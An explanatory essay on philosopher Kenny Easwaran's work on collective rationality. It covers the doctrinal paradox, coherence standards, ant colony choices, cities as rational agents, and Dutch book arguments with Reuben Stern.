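# Kenny Easwaran on the rationality of groups and cities

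## From group judgments to ant colonies, 2014 to 2017

Philosophers and economists who study collective rationality ask whether a group can be rational or irrational as a group, and what standard to judge it by. Kenny Easwaran takes literally some remarks like "the company has lost its mind" or "the committee does not know what it wants", while many philosophers treat them as shorthand for facts about individual people. He argues that the standard for a group is the same one that applies to a single person.

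Easwaran is a philosopher of probability and of decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Easwaran earned a doctorate in logic and the methodology of science from Berkeley in 2008, held posts at the University of Southern California and Texas A&M University, and moved to the University of California, Irvine, in 2023 (Easwaran 2023, curriculum vitae). UC Irvine's *New faculty interview* (2023) describes the research as a study of how humans, animals and artificial intelligence achieve goals in an uncertain world.

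### Means and ends

Easwaran uses a thin notion of rationality, on which people are rational to the extent that they are good at realising their desires, whatever those are. Philosophers usually trace this means-ends rationality to David Hume. Hume held that a person's choice of means, or a false belief behind a desire, can be contrary to reason, but the desire itself cannot. In his most famous example, it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger.

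In May 2017 Easwaran took questions from the public on Reddit. One reader asked about a patient with dementia choosing between a stack of hundred-dollar bills and a sack of pennies, who takes the pennies because copper is her favourite colour. Easwaran (2017), in *I'm Kenny Easwaran, philosopher working on formal epistemology, decision theory*, replied that if her goals involve shiny copper things and not buying anything, she should take the pennies. In another sense the bills are the better choice, since taking them is a more reliable way to provide for one's future interests. Easwaran compared this to the dispute in the theory of knowledge between those who ask whether a belief makes sense from the inside and those who ask whether the believer's methods work.

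The answer also set a lower limit on what counts as an agent. Someone whose desires had lost all connection with their actions would no longer be an agent in the relevant sense, so this kind of rationality would not apply to them. Easwaran attached no moral significance to this, since such a person can still suffer and feel joy. Likewise, a crowd whose actions respond to no desire cannot be judged rational or irrational in this sense.

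Many philosophers doubt that groups get past that limit, because desires and beliefs seem to require a mind and a group does not obviously have one. In *A Role for Judgment Aggregation in Coauthoring Scientific Papers*, Bright, Dang and Heesen (2017) survey the positions on group belief. Summativists hold that a group believes something just when all or most of its members do. Margaret Gilbert holds that a group believes what its members openly commit to accepting as the group's view, even if they privately think otherwise. K. Brad Wray denies that groups have beliefs at all. He argues that real beliefs are involuntary and hard to change, whereas groups deliberately adopt positions to achieve a goal and drop them for irrelevant reasons.

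One reply to these doubts is that a person is a kind of collection too. A time slice is a person as they are at one moment, and a person's life is a series of time slices. The one that sets an alarm for six wants something different from the one that switches it off. If disagreement among its members were enough to stop a group from being an agent, it would threaten the status of individual people as agents too. Easwaran reviewed Brian Hedden's book on this theme, *Reasons without Persons*, in 2017, and he and Stern later wrote about the parallel between a person's time slices and a group's members in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*.

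### The doctrinal paradox

Easwaran's first publication on groups was about belief and addressed a puzzle from law. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
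| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's votes are consistent. Judge 2 finds no liability because he sees no breach, and Judge 3 finds none because he sees no contract. Yet by two votes to one the court holds that there was a contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), who named this the doctrinal paradox in earlier work, point out that in most cases a court reaches the same outcome whether it votes on the issues or on the case as a whole, but that sometimes the outcomes differ. The problem has come up in practice. *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) cites *Arizona v. Fulminante*, a US Supreme Court case about a possibly coerced confession.

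Christian List and Philip Pettit see a dilemma here. The court can vote on the premises and derive the conclusion, in which case the defendant is liable although two of the three judges think otherwise. Or it can vote on the conclusion alone, in which case the defendant goes free and the court has no agreed set of reasons to offer. List and Pettit also proved that the trouble is not special to majority voting. As Hedden, in *Reasons, Coherence, and Group Rationality*, reports, their theorem rules out any method of combining judgments that meets four conditions:

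- Universal Domain: the method works for every combination of consistent individual views.
- Collective Rationality: the views that come out are themselves consistent and complete.
- Anonymity: it does not matter which member holds which view.
- Systematicity: the group's view on each question depends only on the members' views on that question, and in the same way for every question.

Voting on the premises avoids the theorem by giving up Systematicity, since the court no longer consults the judges' opinions about liability. List and Pettit find this acceptable. A group that gives up Systematicity can hold a view that most of its members reject, which is part of why List and Pettit think a group can be an agent in its own right.

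Requiring a larger majority does not always make a group's judgments consistent. In *When to defer to supermajority testimony*, List (2006) describes four people who consider four claims: *p*, *q*, *r*, and "*p*, *q* and *r* are not all true". Each person rejects a different claim and accepts the other three, which are consistent. Every claim then has the support of 75 per cent of the group, but the four cannot all be true.

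In general, when *k* claims are inconsistent together but removing any one makes the rest consistent, all *k* can win majorities of at most (*k* − 1)/*k*. If every claim had more support than that, fewer than one member in *k* would reject each claim, so at least one member would reject none of them and be inconsistent. For the contract case, with the law held fixed, *k* is 3 and any threshold above two-thirds is safe. As the questions become more numerous and more closely connected, *k* grows and the safe threshold approaches unanimity. With any threshold short of unanimity, the group may also accept several claims but fail to accept something that follows from them.

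### A weaker standard of coherence

All of this assumes that a rational set of beliefs must be consistent. *Individual Coherence and Group Coherence* (2014), by Briggs, Cariani, Easwaran and Branden Fitelson, questioned that assumption. It starts with the preface paradox, in which an author who has researched a book carefully believes each claim in it, but also believes that at least one is false, because most books contain errors. Those beliefs cannot all be true, yet the author seems entirely reasonable. If one careful author can't be expected to be consistent, the court's inconsistency is weaker evidence that something has gone wrong.

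The chapter replaces it with a less demanding requirement, using a method that Easwaran and Fitelson set out in *Accuracy, Coherence, and Evidence* (2015). They consider a person who answers yes or no to every question on a fixed list, and they count how many of those answers would be wrong in each possible situation. The answers are *dominated* if some other set of answers would contain no more errors in any possible situation and fewer in at least one. This is a defect the person could discover by reasoning alone. Under the new standard, beliefs are coherent when no alternative dominates them. Consistent beliefs always meet this standard because there is some possible situation in which they contain no errors, but some inconsistent beliefs meet it too.

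The court's verdict is one of them. The table counts errors in the four possible situations, for the majority's answers and for the three repairs that change a single answer.

| Contract, breach, liable | Contract and breach | Contract only | Breach only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, no (majority) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Yes, yes, yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Yes, no, no | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| No, yes, no | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

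Each repair does better in some situations and worse in others. The four remaining combinations of answers are no better, because each contains at least two errors somewhere in the first three columns. So the court is certain to be wrong about something, but no alternative is a safe improvement.

This holds for any odd number of consistent judges and any list of questions. To prove it, suppose some rival set of answers dominated the majority's. Since each judge is consistent, there is a possible situation in which that judge is right about everything. The rival makes no more errors than the majority in that situation, so the judge must agree with the rival on at least half of the questions where the rival and the majority differ. Adding up over all the judges, the rival gets at least half of the total votes on those questions. But the majority's answer got more than half of the votes on every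 one of them, which is a contradiction.

This rescue is limited, because Briggs and colleagues also proved a new impossibility result, which shows that more complex versions of the doctrinal paradox arise even for the weaker standard. An invented example, not taken from the chapter, illustrates how this can happen. A firm will hire at most two of four candidates, A, B, C and D. One observer predicts that it will hire A, B and C, another predicts A, B and D, and the third predicts C and D. The first two predictions are each inconsistent with the limit of two, but no alternative dominates either of them. (If the firm hires any two of an observer's three picks, that observer makes only one mistake, and no single revision does at least as well for all three possible pairs.) By majority vote, the group predicts that the firm will hire all four. It would do better to predict that the firm will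 hire none. Both predictions make two errors if the firm hires two candidates, but the group's prediction makes three errors rather than one if the firm hires one candidate, and four rather than zero if it hires no one.

Majority voting produces a coherent group when its members are consistent, but it can produce an incoherent group when they are merely coherent. This is awkward for anyone who wants a single standard for people and groups, because the argument for relaxing the standard from consistency to coherence was that real people are often inconsistent.

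Hedden thinks the whole approach is wrong to start from members' opinions. What a person ought to believe depends on what their evidence supports, and on Hedden's view a group likewise ought to believe what its evidence supports, whatever its members think. If evidence consists only of truths, and any body of evidence supports just one attitude to each claim, then a group that follows its evidence will automatically be coherent. Many philosophers reject the second assumption, and Hedden leaves open what exactly a group's evidence is. Hedden also concedes that this view is less plausible for preferences than for beliefs, which matters here because Easwaran's later argument about groups depends on desires.

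### Rationality as a virtue of systems

By 2017 Easwaran had moved from what groups believe to what groups do. In November 2016 they had given a first talk on the city as an agent, an idea they developed in print in 2019. In the Reddit session they sketched the theory behind it, warning that they did not yet have a fully worked-out argument. On this sketch, rationality is a virtue that a system can have, and it consists at least partly in achieving the system's aims effectively. A system for forming beliefs is rational if it is good at representing the world accurately, and a system for acting is rational if it is good at bringing about the desired ends.

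A person contains many such systems, which work over different stretches of time. Personality shapes a whole way of life, habits and intentions guide weeks or years, plans deal with particular events, and actions deal with the present moment. One can judge each by how well it serves the person's ends, and Easwaran thinks these judgments can conflict.

The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem. A highly reliable predictor has placed either a million dollars or nothing in a closed box. An open box beside it holds a thousand dollars. You may take only the closed box or take both, and the predictor put in the million only if it expected you to take the closed box alone. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, people who habitually take one box will average $990,000, and people who habitually take both will average $11,000. But by the time you choose, the contents of the closed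 box are fixed, so taking both boxes gets you a thousand dollars more in either case.

Easwaran accepts that the habit that best promotes your ends leads to an action that does not, and that only an irrational habit would lead you to the rational action. They call this a "tragedy of rationality". (In their work on cities, "tragedy" instead means a bad joint result among people who share no goal or cannot coordinate.) When asked whether they would take one box or two, Easwaran said probably one, but added that they would like to be the kind of person who takes one box and then to grab the second by accident.

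Other decision theorists try to pick out the level that counts. Causal decision theorists, who recommend the act that will cause the best results, assess the choice at the last possible moment. Functional decision theorists, in Easwaran's description, assess it at the earliest, a sort of fictional moment when an agent chooses what algorithm to be. Easwaran regards both assessments as legitimate, along with assessments of the points in between, such as planning and education. This neatly avoids taking sides, but it gives two answers to a person standing in front of the boxes who wants to know what to do.

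The definition mentions systems, parts and aims, but it does not require the parts to be inside one head. A firm or a town would therefore qualify if it had aims of its own. Easwaran did not draw that conclusion in the session, and nothing said there shows that groups do have aims.

### Ants and rubbish collection

In 2017 Easwaran wrote a short, playful essay, *Mutualistic Anteractions*, for *The Daily Ant*, a blog that invited philosophers to connect their subject with ants. Later work on the city developed alongside it. The behaviour of individual ants obviously makes up the behaviour of a colony, and Easwaran asks whether the behaviour of a colony can ever make up the behaviour of an individual.

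On Monday nights Easwaran takes a bag of rubbish from the kitchen to a container at the kerb, and on Tuesday the container is empty. Easwaran got rid of the rubbish, but so did the truck driver, the officials who drew up the schedule, the landfill workers and, less directly, the people who made the bag and those who keep the stair lights working. Calling this a collective action by thousands of people obscures the fact that Easwaran took out the rubbish that night, and not their partner, who was cleaning the kitchen. Easwaran therefore treats the other people's work as a tool, so that the resident uses the city's waste service just as they use the plastic bag. Easwaran does not deny that the driver is an agent, but sets the driver's agency aside while discussing the resident.

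Easwaran then reverses the description. A city official who wants the streets clear sends out a flyer listing collection days, and thousands of residents carry their bags to the kerb on the right night. In this description, the official is the agent and Easwaran is part of the tool. The sanitation worker can also be described as the agent, using both the residents and the city to earn a living.

The same reversal works for ants. A scout finds honey in a pantry and lays a trail of scent, and the other ants follow it and empty the jar. We can say that the scout emptied the jar using the workers, or that the workers used the scout to find the honey. The scout can still get credit even if another scout would have found the jar eventually, just as Easwaran still deserves credit for dealing with the bin even though Easwaran's partner would have done it eventually.

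People do not always use each other on equal terms. An enslaved person can use the enslaver only by behaving in ways that might slightly reduce the cruelty. Someone deceived by a partner or an advertiser may believe they are pursuing their own ends when they are serving only the deceiver's. Even when everyone is free and honest, one side often has more agency. The architect Zaha Hadid, for example, had more freedom in using builders than they had in using her. Easwaran therefore rejects the view, which they attribute to some Kantians, that using people as tools is wrong in itself. They argue that nobody in a complex society can avoid it, and that the urgent task is to correct the imbalances that make some of these relations exploitative.

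The essay is about how to assign actions and credit, and it does not argue that ant colonies or cities are rational. Its method counts against quickly concluding that something is a real agent because it can be described well as one. If the same Monday night supports stories about a resident, an official and a driver, then being able to tell one about the city as well proves little. One would need a further test of whether the city pursues anything.

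Biologists have devised one such test, though it measures whether choices are consistent, not whether they achieve an aim. Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt describe it in *Emergence of Group Rationality from Irrational Individuals* (2011). They worked with *Temnothorax* ants, which live in small cavities and prefer a nest with a dark interior and a narrow entrance. They offered single ants and whole colonies two nests, one darker and the other with a better entrance, so that neither was clearly superior. In some trials they added a decoy, a third nest that was plainly worse than one of the two but not plainly worse than the other. The decoy should not change how a chooser ranks the original pair. Single ants failed the test because the decoy shifted their preference between the original nests, while whole colonies passed. An earlier experiment by Susan Edwards and Pratt had also found that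 a decoy did not sway colonies.

The likely explanation is that an ant on its own has to visit several nests and compare them, and the decoy distorts that comparison, whereas most scouts in a colony see only one site. Each scout recruits nestmates more or less readily depending on how good its site seems, and the colony moves to the site where numbers build up fastest. The colony's choice can therefore be more consistent than those of its individual ants. In the doctrinal paradox, by contrast, consistent judges form an inconsistent court, so the rationality or irrationality of a group's members does not determine whether the group is rational.

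## A city as a rational agent, 2019

Biologists can check an ant colony's choices for consistency because the colony moves into one nest at a time. A city rarely makes a single choice like that, and what it wants is not obvious. In *The Concept of Rationality for a City*, Easwaran (2019) tries to explain what a city wants and how those wants shape what its people do together.

The paper starts with differences between cities a traveller might notice. In Washington, people stand on the right of an escalator so that others can walk on the left, while in Los Angeles they stand anywhere and block anyone hurrying for a train. New York and San Francisco carry rainwater and sewage in the same pipes, which can spill untreated sewage into rivers in heavy rain, but Los Angeles and Dallas use separate ones. People naturally call some of these arrangements more rational than others.

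Easwaran argues against Hedden, who thinks that judgments of rationality apply most basically to a time slice of a person, and not even to the person who lasts over time. In a passage that Easwaran quotes, Hedden treats the rationality of laws and city plans as derivative. On his view, a plan is irrational because it results from or causes irrational beliefs, desires or actions, or perhaps only because it is inefficient or arbitrary. Easwaran thinks that a city can literally be irrational.

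A group can be rational or irrational by the means-ends standard if it has desires that shape what it does. The people of a city share many desires because they have similar bodies and live in the same place. They also constantly affect each other, which allows those desires to shape their joint behaviour. A city is therefore rational to the extent that its people's collective practices let them all live the different kinds of life they are trying to live.

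### What counts as a group's desire and behaviour

For Easwaran, a group has a desire if its members happen to share it, even if none of them knows that the others have it or cares whether the others get what they want. His main examples are "that I can get across town quickly", "that I can breathe clean air" and "that I can easily get clean water". These desires are *indexical*, meaning that "I" refers to a different person in each case. They are also mostly instrumental, so people with very different lives can share them. One person wants to cross town to see his mother, another to try a new Thai restaurant and a third to get to work. Each would be just as happy if the destination were next door.

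Group behaviour also requires the members to interact enough for their shared desires to affect what they do together, but any causal route will do. Government is one route, though Easwaran thinks it accounts for a fairly small part of how a city coordinates. Drivers in Los Angeles illegally keep turning left for several seconds after the signal goes red, and they do the same in West Hollywood and Beverly Hills, which have their own governments. People pick up such habits by repeatedly meeting others who have them, often without consciously choosing to.

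Margaret Gilbert's account of groups is much stricter. *Walking Together* (Gilbert 1990) describes Sue Jones out for a walk when Jack Smith begins to walk beside her. Each wants to go on walking beside the other, but neither knows that the other wants this. Gilbert denies that they are walking together, even if their goals are common knowledge. If they were walking together and Jack absent-mindedly drew ahead, Sue would be entitled to rebuke him, and both would understand this. Sharing a goal doesn't give her that right, even if they have told each other about it.

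On Gilbert's view, Jack and Sue have to form a *plural subject*. Each expresses willingness to pursue the goal jointly with the other. Once both have done so, they are both committed, and neither can release themselves alone. The resulting obligation comes from their walking together. It is not just a matter of self-interest, and Gilbert doubts that it is a moral obligation.

Easwaran requires no such commitment. If Sue can make a noise that slows Jack down, their behaviour can respond to their shared desire, whether or not she has any right to complain. A car horn can do the same for a street full of drivers. The two philosophers are largely answering different questions, since Gilbert asks what makes people a group with obligations to one another and Easwaran asks how well a collection of people is achieving what its members want. A drawback of Easwaran's weaker account is that even if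 a city is irrational because its people block the escalators, his conditions don't imply that any particular person has a duty to move.

A second objection concerns the phrase "any causal route". In an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, a climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of him. This desire unnerves the climber so much that his hand shakes and he lets go. His desire caused the result he wanted, but he did not let go intentionally, and most philosophers would not judge it as a rational or irrational action. Easwaran admits that the account seems to include some cases like this.

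Easwaran replies that we often judge behaviour that people have little direct control over. Athletes, surgeons and painters train their reflexes, and having the right ones is part of being good at what they do. A would-be microbiologist who never practises with a pipette may spill a sample because her hand trembles. The tremble itself may not be irrational, but it shows something irrational in how she has pursued her goal over the years.

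This shows that reflexes can count for or against an agent, but it does not deal with lucky accidents. Suppose the people of a city want less traffic so badly that they become furious drivers, and their crashes close so many roads that most people stay at home. Their desire has reduced traffic, but the city has shown no skill. Easwaran could exclude such cases by requiring that the behaviour would usually serve the desire in other circumstances too. This requirement would still allow trained reflexes while ruling out the climber's shaking hand.

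### Too many agents?

Under conditions this weak, almost any crowd may count as an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes John Searle's example of people scattered around a park who run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. They all want to stay dry, and they avoid bumping into one another. Searle contrasts them with dancers who make exactly the same movements as part of a performance, and he thinks only the dancers are acting together.

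Easwaran does not discuss this case, but the paper requires members to interact enough for "the fact of their collective desires" to shape what they do. Read strictly, this means that sharing the desire must make a difference to their behavior. A picnicker would run to the shelter even if everyone else enjoyed the rain, so the run itself does not meet the requirement, although the dodging might. The escalator custom does meet it, because standing on the right is useful only where other people want to get past.

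Even on a strict reading, Easwaran's conditions are broad. Searle also imagines business school graduates who each pursue their own profit, believing that this will benefit humanity through Adam Smith's invisible hand, and he denies that they act collectively. But buyers and sellers respond to what other people want, so a market of such graduates would probably meet Easwaran's conditions, as would the world economy.

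Easwaran accepts this kind of result. Any way of defining group desire and group behaviour gives some notion of group rationality, and the question is whether that notion is interesting enough to study. Easwaran is willing to call the city's version "pseudo-rationality", and suggests that "skill" or "ability" may be a better word. That makes the view easier to defend, but it narrows the disagreement with Hedden, who could agree that cities differ in skill and still deny that they are rational in the sense that people are. The remaining claim is that cities have enough of this agency to be worth judging, and whether that is true depends on facts about how people live.

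### Why the unit is the urban area

Easwaran uses "city" to mean roughly what the US Census Bureau called an "urbanized area", which includes the suburbs. The legal municipality is usually the wrong unit because daily life crosses its borders. In the Los Angeles area, one water district supplies more than 300 municipalities, and the City of Los Angeles takes sewage from 30. A municipal definition might also leave out people with no legal right to live there, such as a factory worker on an expired visa or a migrant in Beijing whose residence permit ties them to a distant province. They need clean air and working transport as much as anyone, and their neighbours depend on the businesses that employ them.

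Easwaran's main illustration is Manhattan, which he says has 2 million residents and 4 million people on an average weekday. Someone in Yonkers or Fort Lee who never goes there still has neighbours, customers or doctors who do, and someone who never leaves Manhattan relies on the people who come in every day. The resident figure is too high. *The Dynamic Population of Manhattan* (Moss and Qing, 2012) also estimates about 4 million people on a typical weekday, but gives 1.6 million residents and 2.05 million people on a weekday night. The U.S. Census Bureau's *New York County, New York* gives 1,664,862 residents for July 2025. The lower figure strengthens Easwaran's point about how much Manhattan depends on outsiders.

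Working from home is a more serious complication. Easwaran says that if people did not need to be physically near the things they care about, they might live on isolated farmsteads with satellite phones and have little interest in efficient travel. The pandemic was a small move in that direction. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Growth in Home-Based Work Decreased Manhattan's Commuter-Adjusted Population by 800,000* (2023) compares 2019 with 2021, counting residents and commuters but not tourists or students. Manhattan's working-hours population fell by about 800,000, while Brooklyn's rose by about 300,000 as the number of Brooklyn residents working from home grew from about 59,000 to 325,000. Much of the work had moved to other parts of the same urban area. That fits Easwaran's choice of the urban area as his unit, but fewer people shared the daily experience of commuting into Manhattan.

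Easwaran concludes that the urban area is one of the strongest units, though his view allows for larger and smaller agents too. Neighbourhoods and nations also have shared interests. People in San Francisco's Chinatown, for example, cared much more than people in other districts about the subway tunnel being built beneath them. But most people work, shop or see friends outside their own neighbourhood, and leave the urban area only for occasional longer trips. Nations supply much of the law and sometimes health insurance, but water, sewage and transport are usually local or regional. Some urban areas also cross national borders, as Detroit and Windsor do.

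### Which needs a city should serve

Some cities have goals much more specific than clean water. Los Alamos worked towards one goal during the Manhattan Project, and many towns have grown up around one factory or mine. Since means-ends rationality puts no limits on what an agent may want, one might expect such a city to put its main industry first.

Easwaran argues that a city should usually prioritize needs that almost everyone has. Industries fail and cultures change, sometimes within one lifetime, and many former mining communities are now ghost towns. Trading cities with mixed populations have often outlived the empires that ruled them. Constantinople became Istanbul, and the Greek port of Massalia became Roman and then French Marseille. A city will therefore probably serve its people better in the long run by setting safety standards for all employers than by giving tax breaks to the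 film industry.

The same reasoning applies to public transport. The transit consultant Jarrett Walker criticises networks that mainly carry office workers into the centre in the morning and out again in the evening. Where a large area is dense enough, he recommends a grid of frequent, all-day routes on which most passengers change once. The grid helps people get to school, shops and friends as well as work. Walker also puts usefulness ahead of a pleasant ride, and Easwaran agrees that a crowded bus must be useful, however unpleasant it is.

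The argument is about long-run success, so it is weaker where people do not expect to stay. Miners who plan to earn good money for ten years and leave may reasonably want their town to spend everything on the mine. A few famous diverse cities that survived also cannot show how often diverse cities last. Easwaran's advice is best read as a sensible default for people who want their city to keep functioning.

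### When everyone drives

People can share a desire in Easwaran's sense and still hinder each other. In an example from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), each commuter goes faster by driving, but if they all drive, each goes slower than if they had all taken the bus.

In an invented example, a thousand people travel to work along one road. If *n* of them drive, the trip takes 20 + *n*/25 minutes by car and ten minutes longer by bus.

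| | Journey by car | Journey by bus |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else drives | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Everyone else drives | 60 minutes | 70 minutes |

Whatever the others do, each person saves about ten minutes by driving. But when everyone drives, each trip takes 60 minutes, instead of the 30 it would take if everyone rode the bus. (Times are rounded to the nearest minute.)

Parfit shows that this can happen when each person has a different aim, but not when people successfully pursue a single common aim, such as making the average journey as short as possible. Easwaran's shared desires are of the first kind, because "that I cross town quickly" is about a different person for each resident. So residents' parallel desires do not show that they have a common goal.

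This doesn't refute Easwaran, because the example shows why one might want to judge the city separately. Each commuter chooses the fastest option, but together they do a poor job of satisfying a desire they all have. Easwaran would call the result a tragedy if the commuters had no way to coordinate, but it is fair to call it irrational if they could have agreed on bus lanes or a toll.

New York found a way to coordinate through a toll. Since January 2025, drivers have had to pay $9 to enter the central business district for most of the day. In *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026) used Google Maps data to compare New York with other large American cities, and found that the toll raised speeds inside the zone by 11 per cent. Speeds also rose outside it, so many drivers who paid nothing had faster journeys. But the toll had little effect on air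 quality, which is another of Easwaran's shared desires.

The toll also shows that real cases can be more complicated than Parfit's, because it leaves anyone who would rather have the $9 than a faster journey worse off. Similarly, if a new bus route can pass your door or mine but not both, coordination will not give us both what we want. Judging a city in such cases requires deciding how much one person's gain counts against another's loss, and Easwaran gives no rule for this.

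### Unusual residents, factions and old pipes

Some residents do not share the usual needs. A person with a mobility aid may need to get everywhere by car, and be worse off when a city creates pedestrian zones. Members of the Satmar Hasidic community in Brooklyn get much of what they need from one another, and the Branch Davidians near Waco cut themselves off even more. Easwaran considers saying that people whose interests differ enough are not part of the collective agent, although even they share an interest in clean air and groundwater. Easwaran also suggests that membership could come in degrees, depending on how many of the common desires a person has.

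Either answer makes it too easy for a city to look rational. A city could improve its score by not counting the people it serves worst, or by giving them less weight. Easwaran only partly answers this kind of worry. Designers introduced ramps at street crossings for disabled people, but the ramps also help children, cyclists and anyone carrying something large. Audible crossing signals help blind people and also people who are looking the other way. So a city that considers unusual needs may discover desires that nearly everyone has. That is a good reason to consider unusual needs, but it does not help people whose needs really are unusual.

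Ryan Muldoon, who commented on the paper at a colloquium in Chapel Hill, raised most of the remaining challenges. One is that a city may do badly because one faction has beaten another. If voters demolish a downtown block for a stadium they will use a dozen nights a year, the city has acted against its own interests. Zoning that helps the middle class and harms the working class seems different, because some people got what they wanted. Easwaran compares the zoning case to weakness of will. Someone at a party wants to stay tonight, and tomorrow will want not to have a hangover. Both selves want the person to be alert tomorrow for the sake of long-term plans, but tonight's self wins and damages a goal they share.

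The comparison works only if the winners also damage something they want. Exclusionary zoning might do this by driving away the workers whom middle-class residents rely on. If it does not harm the middle class, it frustrates no shared desire, and on Easwaran's account the result may be tragic for the working class without being irrational for the city.

Another challenge is that cities inherit infrastructure. Boston's irregular streets and New York's combined sewers may have made sense when people built them, and replacing them now could cost more than it is worth. Easwaran replies that people have infrastructure too. Education and exercise prepare them for later goals, while old injuries and unfortunate tattoos limit what they can do. A habit of waking early may help someone on most days but hurt after a late night, just as San Francisco's street grid is convenient in most places but extremely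 steep in others. Easwaran leaves open whether to call these problems irrational now or only a sign of past irrationality.

### Rationality and justice

A city that is rational in this sense will often do what justice requires. It will provide clean water and public transport for everyone, and it will try to reduce poverty, because poverty also harms the neighbours of the poor. But Easwaran does not claim that a rational city is always just. Baron Haussmann demolished many poor neighbourhoods to build the boulevards that helped make Paris the successful city it is. New York took land from Black neighbourhoods of freed slaves to create Central Park, which benefits the city's current residents.

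Some ruthless projects fail even by the thinner standard. American urban renewal in the 1960s forced many people from their homes to ease traffic and remove blight, but ended up causing congestion and shrinking the tax base. Easwaran finds a parallel within a single life. Someone who spends their youth training for adulthood may become a person with different values, so the one who made the sacrifices is not quite the one who benefits. Easwaran calls this "a kind of gentrification of the soul" and accepts that the analogy has problems. One difference is that the student usually still exists to enjoy some of the benefits, while a family evicted for a boulevard may have to leave the city.

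These cases also raise the question of whose desires count. The people who lost their homes belonged to the city at the time, and they presumably wanted stable homes and easy journeys as much as anyone. The projects look much worse judged by their desires than by those of people living there a century later. Easwaran does not say how to choose between these groups.

In *City Actions*, a response by an MIT urban studies student, Hill (2020) proposes a more demanding standard, on which a city acts rationally when it efficiently pursues a desire that it *ought* to have. Hill also relies more than Easwaran does on ordinary language. "It is rational for New York to social distance" sounds natural, and it means something different from a sentence about New Yorkers, who could keep their distance from people anywhere. This is weak evidence against Hedden, who agrees that people talk this way but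 disagrees about what makes such talk true.

Under Hill's standard, we can call a city irrational for wanting the wrong things, such as keeping poorer people out. But to apply it, we need to know what a city ought to want, the question Easwaran's approach was meant to avoid. The standard also doesn't automatically condemn Haussmann or the builders of Central Park, because good streets and a large park are reasonable things for a city to want, and the injustice was in how they got them. To condemn them, Hill would have to add that a city ought to want its poorer residents to keep their homes. Hill allows that both notions of rationality could be useful for different purposes.

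## When separate minds ought to agree: the work with Reuben Stern

Besides writing about what people do together in the paper on cities, Easwaran has worked with Reuben Stern on when people ought to believe the same things. Duke University's *Scholarly Works* lists Stern as an associate professor of philosophy, and most of his articles are about causation and decision theory. Their first joint publication was *The Many Ways to Achieve Diachronic Unity* (2018), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume on self-control and decision theory. It is about the unity of a person's life over time, which is what "diachronic" means. *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence* adds groups of people, and argues that the same test decides when a person should agree with their past self and when they should agree with someone else.

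They wrote this second paper for *Towards an Expansive Epistemology*, a Routledge collection edited by Baron Reed and A. K. Flowerree, and were giving talks on it by March 2018. Easwaran's CV still listed the paper as forthcoming in December 2023, and Flowerree's listed the collection as under contract in March 2024. The manuscript is public on PhilArchive, an online philosophy archive.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

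The work with Stern is about credences, which are degrees of confidence from 0 to 1, rather than the yes-or-no judgments of the doctrinal paradox. Credences are coherent when they obey the laws of probability. For example, a Mars rover can land only if it launches, so nobody should be more confident that it will land than that it will launch.

Easwaran and Stern imagine a man who breaks this rule by having a credence of 40 per cent that the rover launches and 60 per cent that it lands. He will accept $45 for a promise to pay $100 if it launches, since he expects the promise to cost him only $40. He will also pay $55 for a ticket worth $100 if it lands, since he values the ticket at $60. He is now down $10. If the rover launches and lands, the two payments of $100 cancel out. If it launches and crashes, he loses another $100, and if it never launches, nobody pays anything more. So he loses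 at least $10 in every case.

Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The main worry is about the other decisions that credences guide, such as whether to move to Pasadena for a job on the rover. Incoherent credences can lead a person to make choices that together defeat that person's own aims.

A similar argument applies to one person over time. Suppose you are 40 per cent confident of the launch and 30 per cent confident of the landing. Your credence in a landing, given a launch, is then 0.3/0.4, or 75 per cent. Bayesians, who treat rational belief as a matter of probability, say that if you learn of the launch and nothing else, you should become 75 per cent confident of the landing. They call this rule *conditionalization*.

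Suppose instead that after the launch you will be 50 per cent confident that the rover will land. Before the launch, you accept bets that together win you $25 if the rover launches and lands, cost you $75 if it launches and crashes, and cancel out if it never launches. These terms are fair at 75 per cent. After the launch, a bookie pays you $50 for a promise of $100 if the rover lands. You then lose $25 either way: if the rover lands, you have received $75 and owe $100, and if it crashes, you have lost $75 and received $50.

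You would still break even if the rover never launched, but a small side bet can turn that into a loss. If you think a launch is 40 per cent likely, you would consider it fair to win $6 if the rover launches and lose $4 if it doesn't. With both bets, you would lose $19 if it launches and $4 if it doesn't.

### A couple with one bank account

David Christensen thought arguments of this second kind prove too much. In a 1991 paper, he imagines shopping with his wife, with whom he shares a bank account. His credence in rain is 25 per cent and hers is 50 per cent. A bookie offers each of them a bet that is fair by their own credence.

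| | His bet | Her bet | The couple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | −$3 | +$2 | −$1 |
| No rain | +$1 | −$2 | −$1 |

The bookie makes a dollar whatever the weather, yet Christensen thinks it is obvious that a husband and wife can reasonably disagree about rain. He argues that if a sure loss does not show that spouses must agree, it does not show that a person must agree with their earlier self either. He accepts the sure-loss argument against the man with the rover bets because a single set of credences lies behind both bets.

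Darrell Rowbottom replied in 2013 that the couple would be irrational if they kept making such bets, because they can talk to each other and neither wants to lose their joint money for nothing. Rowbottom says he consults his own wife before investing a significant sum. Donald Gillies had already extended the Dutch book argument to social groups in 1991, and Simon Fraser University's *Spring 2018 Colloquium Series* (2018) describes Easwaran and Stern's paper as following him. Matthew Kopec later repaired Gillies's argument but concluded that its norms apply to fewer groups than Gillies intended, according to the abstract in PhilArchive's *References in*, a list of works the paper cites.

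Easwaran and Stern largely side with Rowbottom, but they agree with Christensen that no such requirement holds everywhere. They think a collection of different people, or of time slices of one person, ought to have coherent credences to the degree that its members share a goal and can coordinate.

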